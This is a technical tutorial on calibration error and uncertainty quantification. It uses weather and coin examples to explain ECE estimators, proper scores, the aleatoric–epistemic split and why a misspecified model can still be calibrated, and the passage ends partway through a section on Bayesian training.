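# Calibration error as a test of whether a model knows what it does not know

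## Decide what "knowing what it does not know" means

Calibration error measures how far a forecaster's or model's stated probabilities are from the frequencies of the outcomes. If a weather service forecasts a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about thirty of them, its 30% forecasts are well calibrated. Meteorologists developed much of the method for checking forecasts this way, and machine-learning researchers now apply it to image classifiers, medical risk models and language models.

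People often take a low calibration error as evidence that a model knows what it does not know. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes the ideal as a model that can gauge its own knowledge and in effect answer "I don't know" to a request beyond it. But "knows what it does not know" covers at least four different claims, and calibration error bears directly on only one. Separating them takes a few definitions, which rain forecasts can illustrate.

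### A forecast and the model behind it

We must define an event before we can assign it a probability. For the US National Weather Service, a 30% chance of rain means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch falls at a particular point over a stated period (Marsh, 2007, *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*). Y is 1 if that happens and 0 if it does not, and x is the input, such as the morning's air pressure and wind direction.

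A statistical model of rain is a family of rules. Each setting of its parameters, θ, gives one rule for turning pressure and wind into a probability, and the set of all these rules is the model's hypothesis class. Training data seldom single out one rule, so many methods keep a distribution over parameters, p(θ), which gives each rule a weight. It may be a Bayesian posterior, the weights that follow from updating on the data, or an ensemble, a handful of separately trained copies with equal weight. Averaging the rules by weight gives the predictive distribution:

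p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ) dθ

Suppose three rules remain, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and they give probabilities of 20%, 30% and 55% for rain tomorrow. The forecast is 0.10 + 0.09 + 0.11 = 30%. Anyone who sees only the forecast cannot tell whether the three rules agreed.

Now suppose every rule in the family gives pressure the same effect whatever the wind, while in reality pressure matters only when the wind blows off the sea. No setting of the parameters reproduces the real pattern. This is misspecification, which *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2022) defines as the truth lying outside the hypothesis class. The paper's example is a regression model that assumes Gaussian noise when the real noise has heavy tails. Even with infinite training data, this model never reaches the true distribution.

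In this literature, "infinite data" can mean unlimited training data or unlimited test data. Unlimited training data can move all the weight onto the best rule in the class, but cannot add a rule to the class. Unlimited test data leave the model unchanged and only remove the sampling noise from a comparison between its forecasts and the outcomes.

The "true" probability for an input also needs a definition. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, write it as p\*(x), the chance that Y = 1 among cases with input x, and point out that nobody ever observes it, because a day is either wet or dry. It also depends on what x includes, so a forecaster who measures humidity as well has a different p\*. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues more broadly that every probability, even one for a symmetrical die,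 comes from a chosen description of the situation and a chosen way of turning that description into a number. One can doubt that general claim and still accept that "the true probability of rain tomorrow" has no meaning until someone says which measurements it is conditional on.

### Calibration

A forecaster of a yes-or-no event is calibrated if, for every probability p that the forecaster uses,

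P(Y = 1 | forecast = p) = p

The calibration error is the average absolute gap between the two sides over the population of cases. In practice, people estimate it by sorting forecasts into bins. The binned estimate is usually called the expected calibration error (ECE), though Gopalan and Hu use that name for the population quantity.

Calibrated forecasts are useful for making decisions. Gopalan and Hu imagine someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by going without one on a wet day. If they know the true probabilities, the best policy is to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. The same threshold is best if they have only calibrated forecasts to go on. But calibration does not determine a single correct forecast. Two forecasters can give 60% and 30% for the same day and both be calibrated, because each groups that day with a different set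 of other days.

For a continuous outcome, such as tomorrow's noon temperature, the forecast is a whole distribution, and the usual check uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the predicted cumulative probability at the observed value. If the forecast gave a 20% chance of 11 degrees or less and the temperature is 11, the PIT value is 0.2. When the forecasts are correct, these values are uniform over many days, with a tenth of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5. In symbols, P(F(Y | X) ≤ p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where F is the predicted cumulative distribution. This condition pools all the days together, so the condition for rain is stricter in this respect, because it has to hold separately at each stated probability.

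A uniform PIT is necessary but not sufficient for correct forecasts. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulates 10,000 occasions on which the state of the atmosphere, μ, comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the observation comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the second distribution as the forecast. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of observations, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Both produce essentially flat PIT histograms, but the ideal forecaster's forecasts are sharper, meaning more concentrated. The paper recommends looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

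### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule penalizes each forecast once the outcome is known. For a stated probability p of rain, the Brier score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest. A score is proper if stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper.

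For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true chance of rain is q and the forecaster states p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

If the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). It is lowest only at p = q, because the last term does not depend on the forecast. When the true chance is 30%, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.21, and a hedge at 50% has 0.25. The expected log score, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), also has its minimum at p = q, which can be confirmed by setting its derivative to zero. Some reasonable-looking penalties do not favor honest forecasts. Under the absolute error |p − y|, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, a forecaster who puts the chance at 30% minimizes the expected penalty by forecasting zero. That penalty is 0.30, compared with 0.42 for the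 honest forecast.

Proper scores also detect differences that calibration error misses. If half the days in a town have a 50% chance of rain and the other half have a 10% chance, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who gives each day its true probability. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.17, respectively. But a score alone cannot explain a bad result. Gopalan and Hu observe that a large squared loss may mean that nature is random, or that it follows a pattern too complicated for the hypothesis class and so looks random to the model.

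### Two coins at 50%

Researchers usually call this the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome that would remain even if the forecaster knew the true process. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the process, and more data or a better model could reduce it.

A forecaster has two coins. She knows that the first is fair, but the second's chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The right forecast for the first toss is 50% heads for both. If ten tosses of each coin give eight heads, the forecast for the fair coin stays at 50%, while Bayesian updating moves the forecast for the other to 9/12, or 75%. The uncertainty about the fair coin was all aleatoric, but part of the uncertainty about the other was epistemic, and the tosses reduced that part.

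There are two common ways to measure the parts. One, used in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), splits the variance of the outcome into an aleatoric term, the average of θ(1 − θ) over the possible biases θ, and an epistemic term, the variance of θ. The other, which is more popular, splits the entropy of the predictive distribution, a measure of its unpredictability. The aleatoric term is then the average entropy of the individual rules, and the epistemic term is the remainder, also called the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters.

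| Coin, before any toss | Measure | Aleatoric term | Epistemic term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Variance | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Unknown bias | Variance | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.250 |
| Fair | Entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Unknown bias | Entropy (nats) | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |

A calibration test that uses one toss from each of many such coins only compares forecasts with outcomes. Both groups of coins come up heads half the time after a forecast of 50%, so the test gives the same result for both.

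### The dispute over the split

Researchers disagree about what the terms in the table measure, though the arithmetic is not in dispute. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to mean too many different things. "Aleatoric" has stood for four quantities that coincide only in special cases: the entropy of the process that generates the training data, the entropy of the evaluation data, the entropy that would remain in the model's predictions after infinite further training data, and the average entropy of the model's current rules. "Epistemic" has stood for the spread of the parameters, the expected information gain about them, and the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited training data would bring.

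For the coin of unknown bias, the aleatoric term of 0.5 nats is the model's estimate of how random the tosses are, averaged over its uncertainty about the bias. The actual randomness is zero if the coin has two heads and 0.693 nats if it is fair. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that such estimates can be far off when there is little data, even in toy problems where inference is exact and the model is sure to find the true process eventually. They propose starting from a decision and its losses instead, and defining uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects from the best available action. The reducible part is the amount by which further data would lower that expected loss, which depends on the loss function, the learning method and which data one would collect.

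*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) focuses on the last of these dependencies. It constructs an example with two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair bit. Every training case has input 0, where the label is a coin flip unrelated to the bit. At input 1, the label equals the bit. For a prediction at input 1, the standard mutual-information measure classes all the uncertainty, log 2, as epistemic. No amount of training data from the same source would reduce it, but a single observation at input 1 would remove it entirely. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part that more training data would remove, so the standard measure and the standard definition cannot both be right. Young proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce.

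Some papers also criticize the measure itself. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) points to work in which the epistemic term shrinks as models get larger, even though the gaps in their training data persist. *An Isotropic Approach* cites a proof that mutual information is not highest under complete ignorance, and prefers the variance split partly for that reason. But if complete ignorance means giving every bias equal weight, the variance split is not highest there either. A coin that must have either two heads or two tails gets an epistemic variance of 0.25, three times the value for a coin about which the forecaster knows nothing.

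The distinction between the two coins still holds, because more tosses would change one forecast and not the other. The criticism applies to the habit of treating a model's epistemic term as a measure of how much the model does not know.

Misspecification makes that habit even riskier. Kato and colleagues describe three ways to treat it: assume that the hypothesis class is large enough to contain the truth, ignore the problem (in their view the most common case in the literature), or count it as part of epistemic uncertainty. The definition above does the third, since it refers to a "better model". But a distribution over parameters covers only rules inside the class. Ensembles normally have the same limitation because their members share one hypothesis class. Ten copies of a rain model that cannot represent sea winds may agree closely on a wrong forecast.

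*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines epistemic uncertainty by the error rather than the spread. Its measure is excess risk, the model's expected loss at an input minus the lowest expected loss any predictor could achieve there. Under the Brier score this is (p(x) − p\*(x))², the squared term in the proof above. Excess risk automatically includes error from misspecification. But it depends on p\*, which nobody observes, so it has to be estimated. Lahlou and colleagues do this by training a second model to predict the errors of the first.

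### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who says that a rain model "knows what it does not know" may mean only that it is calibrated, which is to say that its stated probabilities match the frequencies overall. For example, it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30% and on 80% of the days with a forecast of 80%. We can call this the frequency claim.

A patient or a farmer is likely to hear a stronger claim, that the probability is about right for the case at hand. This means that p(x) is close to p\*(x) for each input x. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) calls the exact version instance-wise calibration and contrasts it with ordinary calibration, which groups inputs that receive the same prediction even if their true probabilities differ. The error from this grouping is called grouping loss. If the stronger claim holds exactly, the frequency claim follows, because every day with a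 forecast of 30% has a true chance of 30%. The converse is false, as the forecaster who says 30% every day shows.

An engineer who wants a model to hand difficult cases to a human needs the error-tracking claim to hold, meaning that the model's epistemic uncertainty is high where its avoidable error is high and low where that error is low. The model outputs this uncertainty separately from its forecasts, and the uncertainty can be wrong even when the forecasts look respectable. Lahlou and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian process (a curve-fitting method that also draws an error band) that learns from points at the two ends of an interval. In the gap between them, the true curve runs well outside the band. After five more points, the band shrinks to almost nothing everywhere, so a learner that relied on it would have no reason to explore the gap further.

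The hypothesis-class claim is that the model can represent the true process. *Why Calibration Error is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty* (Gopal, 2021) uses this meaning. In Gopal's view, the distribution over parameters gives access to what a model knows and does not know, and a model whose hypothesis class leaves out the true process "does not actually know what it does not know", however well calibrated it is.

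A small example shows that some of these claims can hold while others fail. Suppose a model has two parameter settings, one under which a coin always lands heads and one under which it always lands tails, with equal weight on each. Someone tests it on a fair coin, without letting it learn from the tosses. It forecasts 50% every time, which is correct for every toss, so the frequency claim and the input-by-input claim both hold exactly. But a fair coin is not in its hypothesis class, and one head and one tail would rule out both settings. The error-tracking claim also fails, because all of the model's uncertainty is about which process generates the tosses, yet its forecasts contain no avoidable error.

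A good hypothesis class also does not guarantee good forecasts. A rain model that can represent the true process may still be badly calibrated if it has trained on only ten days of weather, because it may put most of its weight on the wrong rules.

Calibration error tests the frequency claim directly because it is calculated only from pairs of forecasts and outcomes. It does not use the inputs, the distribution over parameters or the hypothesis class. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) traces this restriction to the statistician Philip Dawid's 1984 principle and identifies the strongest form of calibration that respects it, in which the outcomes that follow any given forecast have exactly the distribution that forecast states. For a yes-or-no event, this condition is P(Y = 1 | forecast = p) = p. A calibration error above zero in the population therefore refutes the frequency claim and the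 exact form of the input-by-input claim. An error of zero establishes the frequency claim for that population but does not settle the other three claims.

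## Measure calibration error and its uncertainty

Calibration error is a property of a population of cases, and a test set is a sample from that population. To estimate the error, an evaluator has to choose which event to check, how to group the forecasts and how to allow for chance. Any of these choices can change the estimate by more than the difference between two models.

### Choose the event

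Unlike a rain forecast, which concerns one event, an image classifier gives a probability to every class, so its calibration can be checked in several ways. Top-label calibration concerns only the class with the highest probability. Of the images that a model labels with 80% confidence, 80% should be labeled correctly. Class-wise calibration applies the same condition to each class separately, including those the model considers unlikely. Full-vector calibration is the strictest, because it requires that among images given the probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the three classes occur in those proportions.

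Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) give an example from driving in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*. Two models assign the same image a 0.9 probability of "no creature", but one assigns the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other to "animal". A top-label check cannot distinguish these outputs, although a car might need to act differently on them.

Their second example is a three-class model that passes the first two checks and fails the third. It issues six forecasts equally often. Each row below is one forecast, with the actual frequency of each class in parentheses after its stated probability:

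| First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (actual 20%) | 30% (actual 20%) | 60% (actual 60%) |
| 10% (actual 0%) | 60% (actual 70%) | 30% (actual 30%) |
| 30% (actual 20%) | 10% (actual 20%) | 60% (actual 60%) |
| 30% (actual 40%) | 60% (actual 50%) | 10% (actual 10%) |
| 60% (actual 70%) | 10% (actual 0%) | 30% (actual 30%) |
| 60% (actual 50%) | 30% (actual 40%) | 10% (actual 10%) |

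The highest probability in each forecast is 60%, and the class given that probability occurs 60% of the time on average. The first two rows both give the first class 10%. It occurs 20% of the time in the first row and 0% in the second, an average of 10%. The errors cancel in the same way for every class and every stated value, yet none of the six forecasts is correct as a whole.

Gruber and Buettner (2022) show in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* that, with ten classes, the top-label and class-wise errors can both be zero while the typical distance between the stated and actual probability vectors is at least 0.94. The maximum possible distance is about 1.41.

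Full-vector calibration is rarely practical to measure, because the number of bins needed to cover the possible vectors grows exponentially with the number of classes. Most studies report top-label calibration instead. Whether that is enough depends on the use. A doctor who would act on a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer needs that 10% to be right, even though the model's top label is something else.

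### Compute the ECE and draw the diagram

For the chosen event, the ECE compares two averages in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |o_b − c_b|

Here n is the number of cases, n_b is the number in bin b, c_b is their average forecast and o_b is the fraction in which the event occurred. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, works through nine images of cats, dogs and toads with five bins of equal width, of which the lowest two are empty:

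| Bin | Top-label probabilities | Correct | c_b | o_b | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.51, 0.58 | 1 of 2 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.63, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 3 of 4 | 0.688 | 0.750 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.83, 0.85, 0.92 | 2 of 3 | 0.867 | 0.667 | 0.067 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.104. With ten bins, the same nine predictions give an ECE of 0.176, or 0.236 if the software puts the forecast of exactly 0.70 in the bin above that edge instead of the one below. Nine cases are far too few for a real test, but binning also affects the ECE on large test sets, though less.

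Bins can have equal width, as here, or equal mass, with the same number of cases in each. Modern classifiers tend to be very confident, so equal-width bins often put most cases in the top one or two bins. Equal-mass bins divide that crowded region more finely.

A reliability diagram plots o_b against c_b, one point per bin, with a diagonal line for perfect calibration. On a top-label diagram, points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin, so the diagram should also show those counts. Vaicenavicius and colleagues instead plot the gap o_b − c_b and add bars for the range of gaps that a perfectly calibrated model would produce by chance, so readers can see which gaps need another explanation.

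### Forecasts of a quantity

For a continuous outcome, such as tomorrow's temperature, the probability integral transform (PIT) replaces the bins. Calibration error can be measured as the average gap between each of the levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 and the fraction of PIT values below that level. Suppose a forecaster gives normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 degree, but the errors have a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Then 26% of the PIT values fall below 0.1 instead of 10%, and the forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 59% of the temperatures.

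Coverage pools all the cases, so intervals that are too narrow on some days and too wide on others can still contain the right share of outcomes overall. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) can detect this because it groups cases by predicted standard deviation and compares that with the actual size of the errors in each group.

There are many such measures, and they often disagree. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, compared 13 of them on 26 datasets and found that some improved while others worsened after the same adjustment to a model. A researcher could therefore pick whichever measure shows an improvement. Wibbeke and colleagues judge the ENCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) the most dependable, but they treat accuracy as part of calibration, which the definition used here does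 not. The CWC is the average width of the intervals, multiplied by a penalty if too few outcomes fall inside them. The "climatological" forecaster described earlier, who ignores the state of the atmosphere, has correct coverage but intervals 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's. The resulting CWC is 41% worse, although both forecasters are calibrated.

### Bins can hide error

Suppose a model forecasts 0.82 for half the cases, and the event occurs in 88% of them. It forecasts 0.88 for the other half, and the event occurs in 82%. Every forecast is off by 0.06, so the true calibration error is 0.06. But a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 contains both groups. The average forecast in that bin is 0.85 and the event occurs in 85% of its cases, so the ECE is zero.

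Even with unlimited test data, a fixed set of bins can underestimate the calibration error but never overestimate it, because forecasts that are too high offset forecasts that are too low in the same bin. Vaicenavicius and colleagues proved this, as did Kumar, Liang and Ma in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019). The binned error is exact only if the forecasts within each bin all err in the same direction. For any set of bins and a model whose outputs continuously cover the range from 0 to 1, Kumar and colleagues construct a population with a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

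They also looked for hidden error in ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. They adjusted a trained network's confidence on 20,000 images, used 5,000 more to set the bins, and measured the error on another 25,000. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins, a statistically significant increase. But finer bins also contain fewer cases, which separately raises the estimate.

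### Small samples create error

Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the fraction of events in a bin of 100 cases with forecasts near 0.8 varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04. The average absolute gap between this fraction and the forecast is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 0.03. Gaps in different bins do not cancel, because the ECE averages their absolute values. Ten such bins, with 1,000 cases in all, therefore give an ECE of about 0.03 when the true error is zero. Reducing this to 0.003 takes 100 times as many cases.

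Gruber and Buettner show that the bias is larger for better-calibrated models, which makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose a model forecasts 0.86 for events that occur 80% of the time, and someone corrects its forecasts to 0.80. With 100 cases per bin, the average ECE falls from 0.062 to 0.032, a drop of only 0.03, although the correction removed an error of 0.06.

The bias can differ even between two perfectly calibrated models. A model that is always certain and always right has an ECE of zero in every sample, but one that always forecasts 50% for a fair coin almost never does. Vaicenavicius and colleagues conclude that the common practice of ranking models by raw ECE alone is unjustified.

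### Correct for the noise or avoid the bins

More bins reduce cancellation but increase noise. One response is to keep the bins and subtract the average amount that noise adds, which is easiest with squared gaps. For a calibrated model, the squared gap in a bin averages p(1 − p)/n_b, or 0.0016 in the example with 100 cases. The debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of this amount, o_b(1 − o_b)/(n_b − 1), from each squared gap. Kumar and colleagues took the method from meteorology and proved that the number of cases it needs grows with the square root of the number of bins. For the uncorrected estimator, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of bins.

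No equally simple formula exists for absolute gaps. Kumar and colleagues instead simulate new frequencies around the observed ones, measure how much the ECE rises on average, and subtract that rise. The correction is a heuristic, but on ImageNet it brought estimates much closer to the value from the full set of 47,000 test images. Neither correction recovers error that has canceled within a bin.

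Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, estimate calibration error without bins. Their estimator, rankECE, sorts the cases by forecast, multiplies each case's error (outcome minus forecast) by the next case's error, and averages the products. Neighbors have almost the same forecast but independent outcomes, so the products average zero if the model is calibrated. If events near a given forecast are 0.06 more or less frequent than stated, the products there average 0.06², or 0.0036. In the example with forecasts of 0.82 and 0.88, nearly all neighbors come from the same group, so the estimate is close to 0.0036, whose square root is the correct error, 0.06.

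Kernel estimators replace bins with a moving average. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, estimate one smooth density for all the forecasts and another for the forecasts that preceded an event. Combining the two with Bayes' rule gives a continuous reliability curve, whose average distance from the diagonal estimates the calibration error. The user must still choose the width of the moving average, which involves the same trade-off as choosing the number of bins. Smooth ECE, a more recent kernel method, sets the width automatically. However, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *V-ECE* that it measures a smoothed quantity rather than the average gap itself, so its values are not directly comparable with an ordinary ECE.

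Berta and colleagues' own method, V-ECE, uses part of the test set to learn whether forecasts of a given size are too low or too high. On the remaining cases, it averages outcome minus forecast where it expects the forecasts to be too low, and forecast minus outcome where it expects them to be too high. If it has learned the directions correctly, the expected average equals the calibration error. Wrong directions can only lower the expected average, so the method doesn't overestimate on average, although chance can push a single estimate above the true value.

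### How the estimators compare

To compare estimators, researchers need to know the true error, which they cannot get from real data. Posocco and Bonnefoy trained four kinds of model on each of 45 synthetic distributions and calculated near-exact errors from two million cases. They then ran the estimators on test sets of 30 to 500 cases. Their kernel method was the most accurate for top-label error at almost every size, but no method was consistently best for class-wise error. Above 300 cases, many estimators performed about equally well. At the smallest sizes, every estimator had large errors, and Posocco and Bonnefoy advise against measuring calibration on so little data.

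Berta and colleagues took the predictions of 176 real yes-or-no classifiers on test sets of 915 to 10,177 cases, fitted a realistic curve relating forecasts to frequencies, and drew new outcomes from that curve, so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that fit and measure on the same cases overestimated the absolute error on 69% to 98% of the draws, while the versions of V-ECE did so on 13% to 34%. But an ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was statistically tied with the default V-ECE in accuracy, and a simpler version of V-ECE was slightly more accurate than both. V-ECE had a clearer advantage on 168 multi-class models, where the existing kernel estimator was too high on 99% of the draws. V-ECE typically estimated about 72% of the true absolute error on these models, so its values are better treated as cautious lower estimates. The fitted curves may also differ from the real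 ones.

Chatterjee and Barber compared rankECE with binned estimates of the squared error, in simulations and on four models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. Estimates with ten bins missed error that changed direction often, while those with one bin for every 20 cases stayed too high at every sample size. RankECE was closer to the true error throughout. For the reviews, though, the "true" error was a debiased binned estimate from 50,000 cases.

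No single estimator was best across these studies. An equal-mass ECE is adequate for a yes-or-no event with thousands of cases and a smooth reliability curve. A second estimator that errs in the other direction, such as V-ECE, is a useful check.

### Test for zero error

An ECE of 0.03 means little until we know what a calibrated model would have scored on the same forecasts. Consistency resampling, which Vaicenavicius and colleagues recommend, answers this by simulation:

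1. Draw a new set of forecasts, with replacement, from those in the test set.
2. Simulate each outcome with the forecast as its probability, so that the simulated model is perfectly calibrated.
3. Calculate the ECE with the same binning method.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the simulated ECE is at least as large as the real one.

That fraction is the p-value. For the ten bins of 100 cases each, with confidence near 0.8, a calibrated model would exceed an ECE of about 0.045 in one sample in 20, so an observed ECE of 0.03 is not evidence of miscalibration.

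The test still depends on the bins. *T-Cal* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2022) presents a version that runs a debiased test with 2, 4, 8 and more bins and applies a stricter threshold to each, so that the overall rate of false alarms stays fixed. Among networks that had classified the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this version detected miscalibration in one adjusted network with an ECE of 0.62% but not in another with a higher ECE of 1.13%.

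RankECE also has a simple test, but its fine resolution reduces its power against broad errors. With 1,000 forecasts near 0.8, it rejects calibration only if the estimated root-mean-square calibration error exceeds about 0.09, compared with about 0.036 for a debiased test with ten bins. The ten-bin test is therefore better at detecting slight overconfidence across all forecasts, while rankECE is better at detecting errors that change direction within bins.

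No test set is large enough to reveal every kind of miscalibration. Suppose a model's forecasts are all very close to 50%, and no two in the test set are equal. In one population, each outcome is a separate coin toss, so the calibration error is practically zero. In another, a single coin toss has fixed the outcome for each possible forecast value, so every case with a forecast of 0.5001 turns out the same way. The true frequency at each forecast is then 0 or 1, and the calibration error is 0.5. The test set looks the same either way, however large it is. Chatterjee and Barber show that for any estimator and any sample size, there are populations for which the estimator is badly wrong on average. RankECE approaches the true error of any one model as the test set grows, but without assumptions about the population, we can't know how large the test set must be.

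A test can reliably detect miscalibration only if the gap between forecast and true frequency varies smoothly, so that similar forecasts have similar gaps. Lee and colleagues prove that continuity alone is not enough. If the gap can change only at a limited rate as the forecast changes, the smallest error a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of cases, so ten times as many cases make it only 2.5 times smaller. Their test limits false alarms even without smoothness. A rejection is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a pass means only that the test found no error of the kind it could detect.

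Rounding the outputs makes the assumption unnecessary. If a model can give only 20 different probabilities, each can be compared with its own observed frequency, so averaging within a bin cannot hide any error. Kumar and colleagues propose a calibrator that does this, though its forecasts are less precise.

### Give an interval and state the choices

With enough test data, almost any real model will fail a test for exactly zero calibration error, so the size of the error matters more than whether the model passes. A confidence interval shows which sizes are compatible with the data. The common way to compute one is the bootstrap, which recalculates the estimate on many resampled copies of the test set. But resampling adds noise, which inflates an uncorrected ECE further, and the bootstrap works poorly near zero because the error cannot be negative. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected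 Calibration Error* (2024) uses a debiased estimator to derive an interval for the square root of the average squared gap, and accounts for the boundary at zero. In its experiments, the interval had valid coverage and was more powerful than resampling methods.

The true calibration error is at least as large as the binned error, so the lower end of an interval for the binned error is also a lower bound on the true error. The upper end bounds only the binned error, unless the outputs are discrete or the gaps are smooth.

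A report of calibration error should include the event, the estimator, the number and type of bins, the sample size and the interval. It should also specify whether the figure is an average absolute gap, an average squared gap or the root of one, because the same model can have an average squared gap of 0.0036 and a root of 0.06. An invented report might read, "Top-label calibration error on 5,000 held-out images was 0.021 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.030), measured as a debiased average absolute gap in 15 equal-mass bins chosen before testing." Someone who tried several bin counts should report all the results, since the most favorable one is partly due to chance.

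## Read a zero with care: a wrong model can be calibrated

With unlimited test data, a calibration error of exactly zero establishes that events occur as often as the model predicts, but the model may still have no parameter setting that matches the true process. The best-known example, from Gopal, uses only normal distributions.

### Zero error without a true setting

In Gopal's model, every outcome comes from the normal distribution N(θ, 1), with mean θ and variance 1. The mean is unknown but the same for every outcome. The distribution over θ is N(0, 1), so values near zero get the most weight.

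To predict one outcome, the model averages over θ. An outcome is θ plus noise with mean 0 and variance 1. θ and the noise are normal and independent, so their variances add, and the predictive distribution is N(0, 2).

Now let the true process be independent draws from N(0, 2). The PIT value of an outcome y is Φ(y/√2), where Φ gives the cumulative probabilities of the standard normal distribution. Because y/√2 is itself a standard normal variable,

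P(Φ(y/√2) ≤ p) = p

for every p between 0 and 1. The PIT is therefore uniform, the 90% intervals contain 90% of the outcomes, and the calibration error is zero. Yet every member of the hypothesis class has a variance of 1, so no value of θ gives the truth. Gopal concludes that, even with infinite data, calibration error would lead people to trust an incorrect model.

The model attributes half of the variance to ignorance of θ, which is epistemic, and half to noise, but in reality all of it is noise. Under the model, a long run of outcomes should have a variance of 1 around some unknown center, whereas the real outcomes have a variance of 2. The model's prediction for any single outcome, N(0, 2), is still exactly right, and nobody could improve on it without further inputs. The mistake affects only predictions about several outcomes together, such as their average.

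It is also a mistake only if all the outcomes share one θ. If each outcome had its own independently drawn θ, the outcomes would be independent draws from N(0, 2) and the model would be correct. Gopal accepts the uniformity test in that case, for instance for an ensemble that picks one of its members at random for every new input. But Bayesian models normally assume a shared θ, because this lets them learn about future outcomes from past ones.

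### Training can expose the fault

The "infinite data" in Gopal's example are test data. The distribution over θ stays at N(0, 1), as if the model had not been trained on any outcomes. Suppose instead that the model is first trained on n outcomes with average ȳ. Bayes' rule then gives θ a normal distribution with mean nȳ/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1). The prediction for the next outcome has the same mean and a variance of 1 + 1/(n + 1). As n grows, ȳ approaches 0 and the prediction approaches N(0, 1), which is too narrow.

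The table gives the share of new outcomes that fall inside the model's 90% intervals, averaged over possible training sets:

| Training outcomes | Predicted variance | Share inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 90.0% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 79.7% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 75.7% |
| Unlimited | 1 | 75.5% |

With unlimited training data, the interval runs from −1.645 to 1.645. The true standard deviation is √2, so the interval extends only 1.163 standard deviations to each side, which covers 75.5% of a normal distribution. About 18% of the PIT values fall below 0.1, and the average gap over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 is about 0.05. The calibration error now shows that the model is wrong, and most of the increase in error has already occurred after a single training outcome.

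In *Better together?*, Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) use the same model and truth to show that learning can make predictions worse. The original prediction, N(0, 2), is the best possible, but training replaces it with N(0, 1), which raises the expected log score from 1.77 to 1.92 (lower is better). To check for this without a separate test set, they suggest adding up the log scores of the updated predictions as the data arrive and comparing the total with the one from using the original prediction throughout.

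If the truth were N(0.5, 1), which is in the hypothesis class, then with unlimited training the prediction would converge to N(0.5, 1) and the calibration error to zero. Gopal notes this convergence in an appendix. The convergence also limits his converse example, in which a correct model has a non-zero error, because that example too keeps the distribution over θ fixed.

### Some training methods keep the zero

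Bayes' rule removes the useful spread because it reweights each value of θ by how well that value alone predicts all the data, regardless of how good the average prediction is. The gap in total log score between the best θ and any other grows with the number of outcomes, so the best one eventually gets all the weight.

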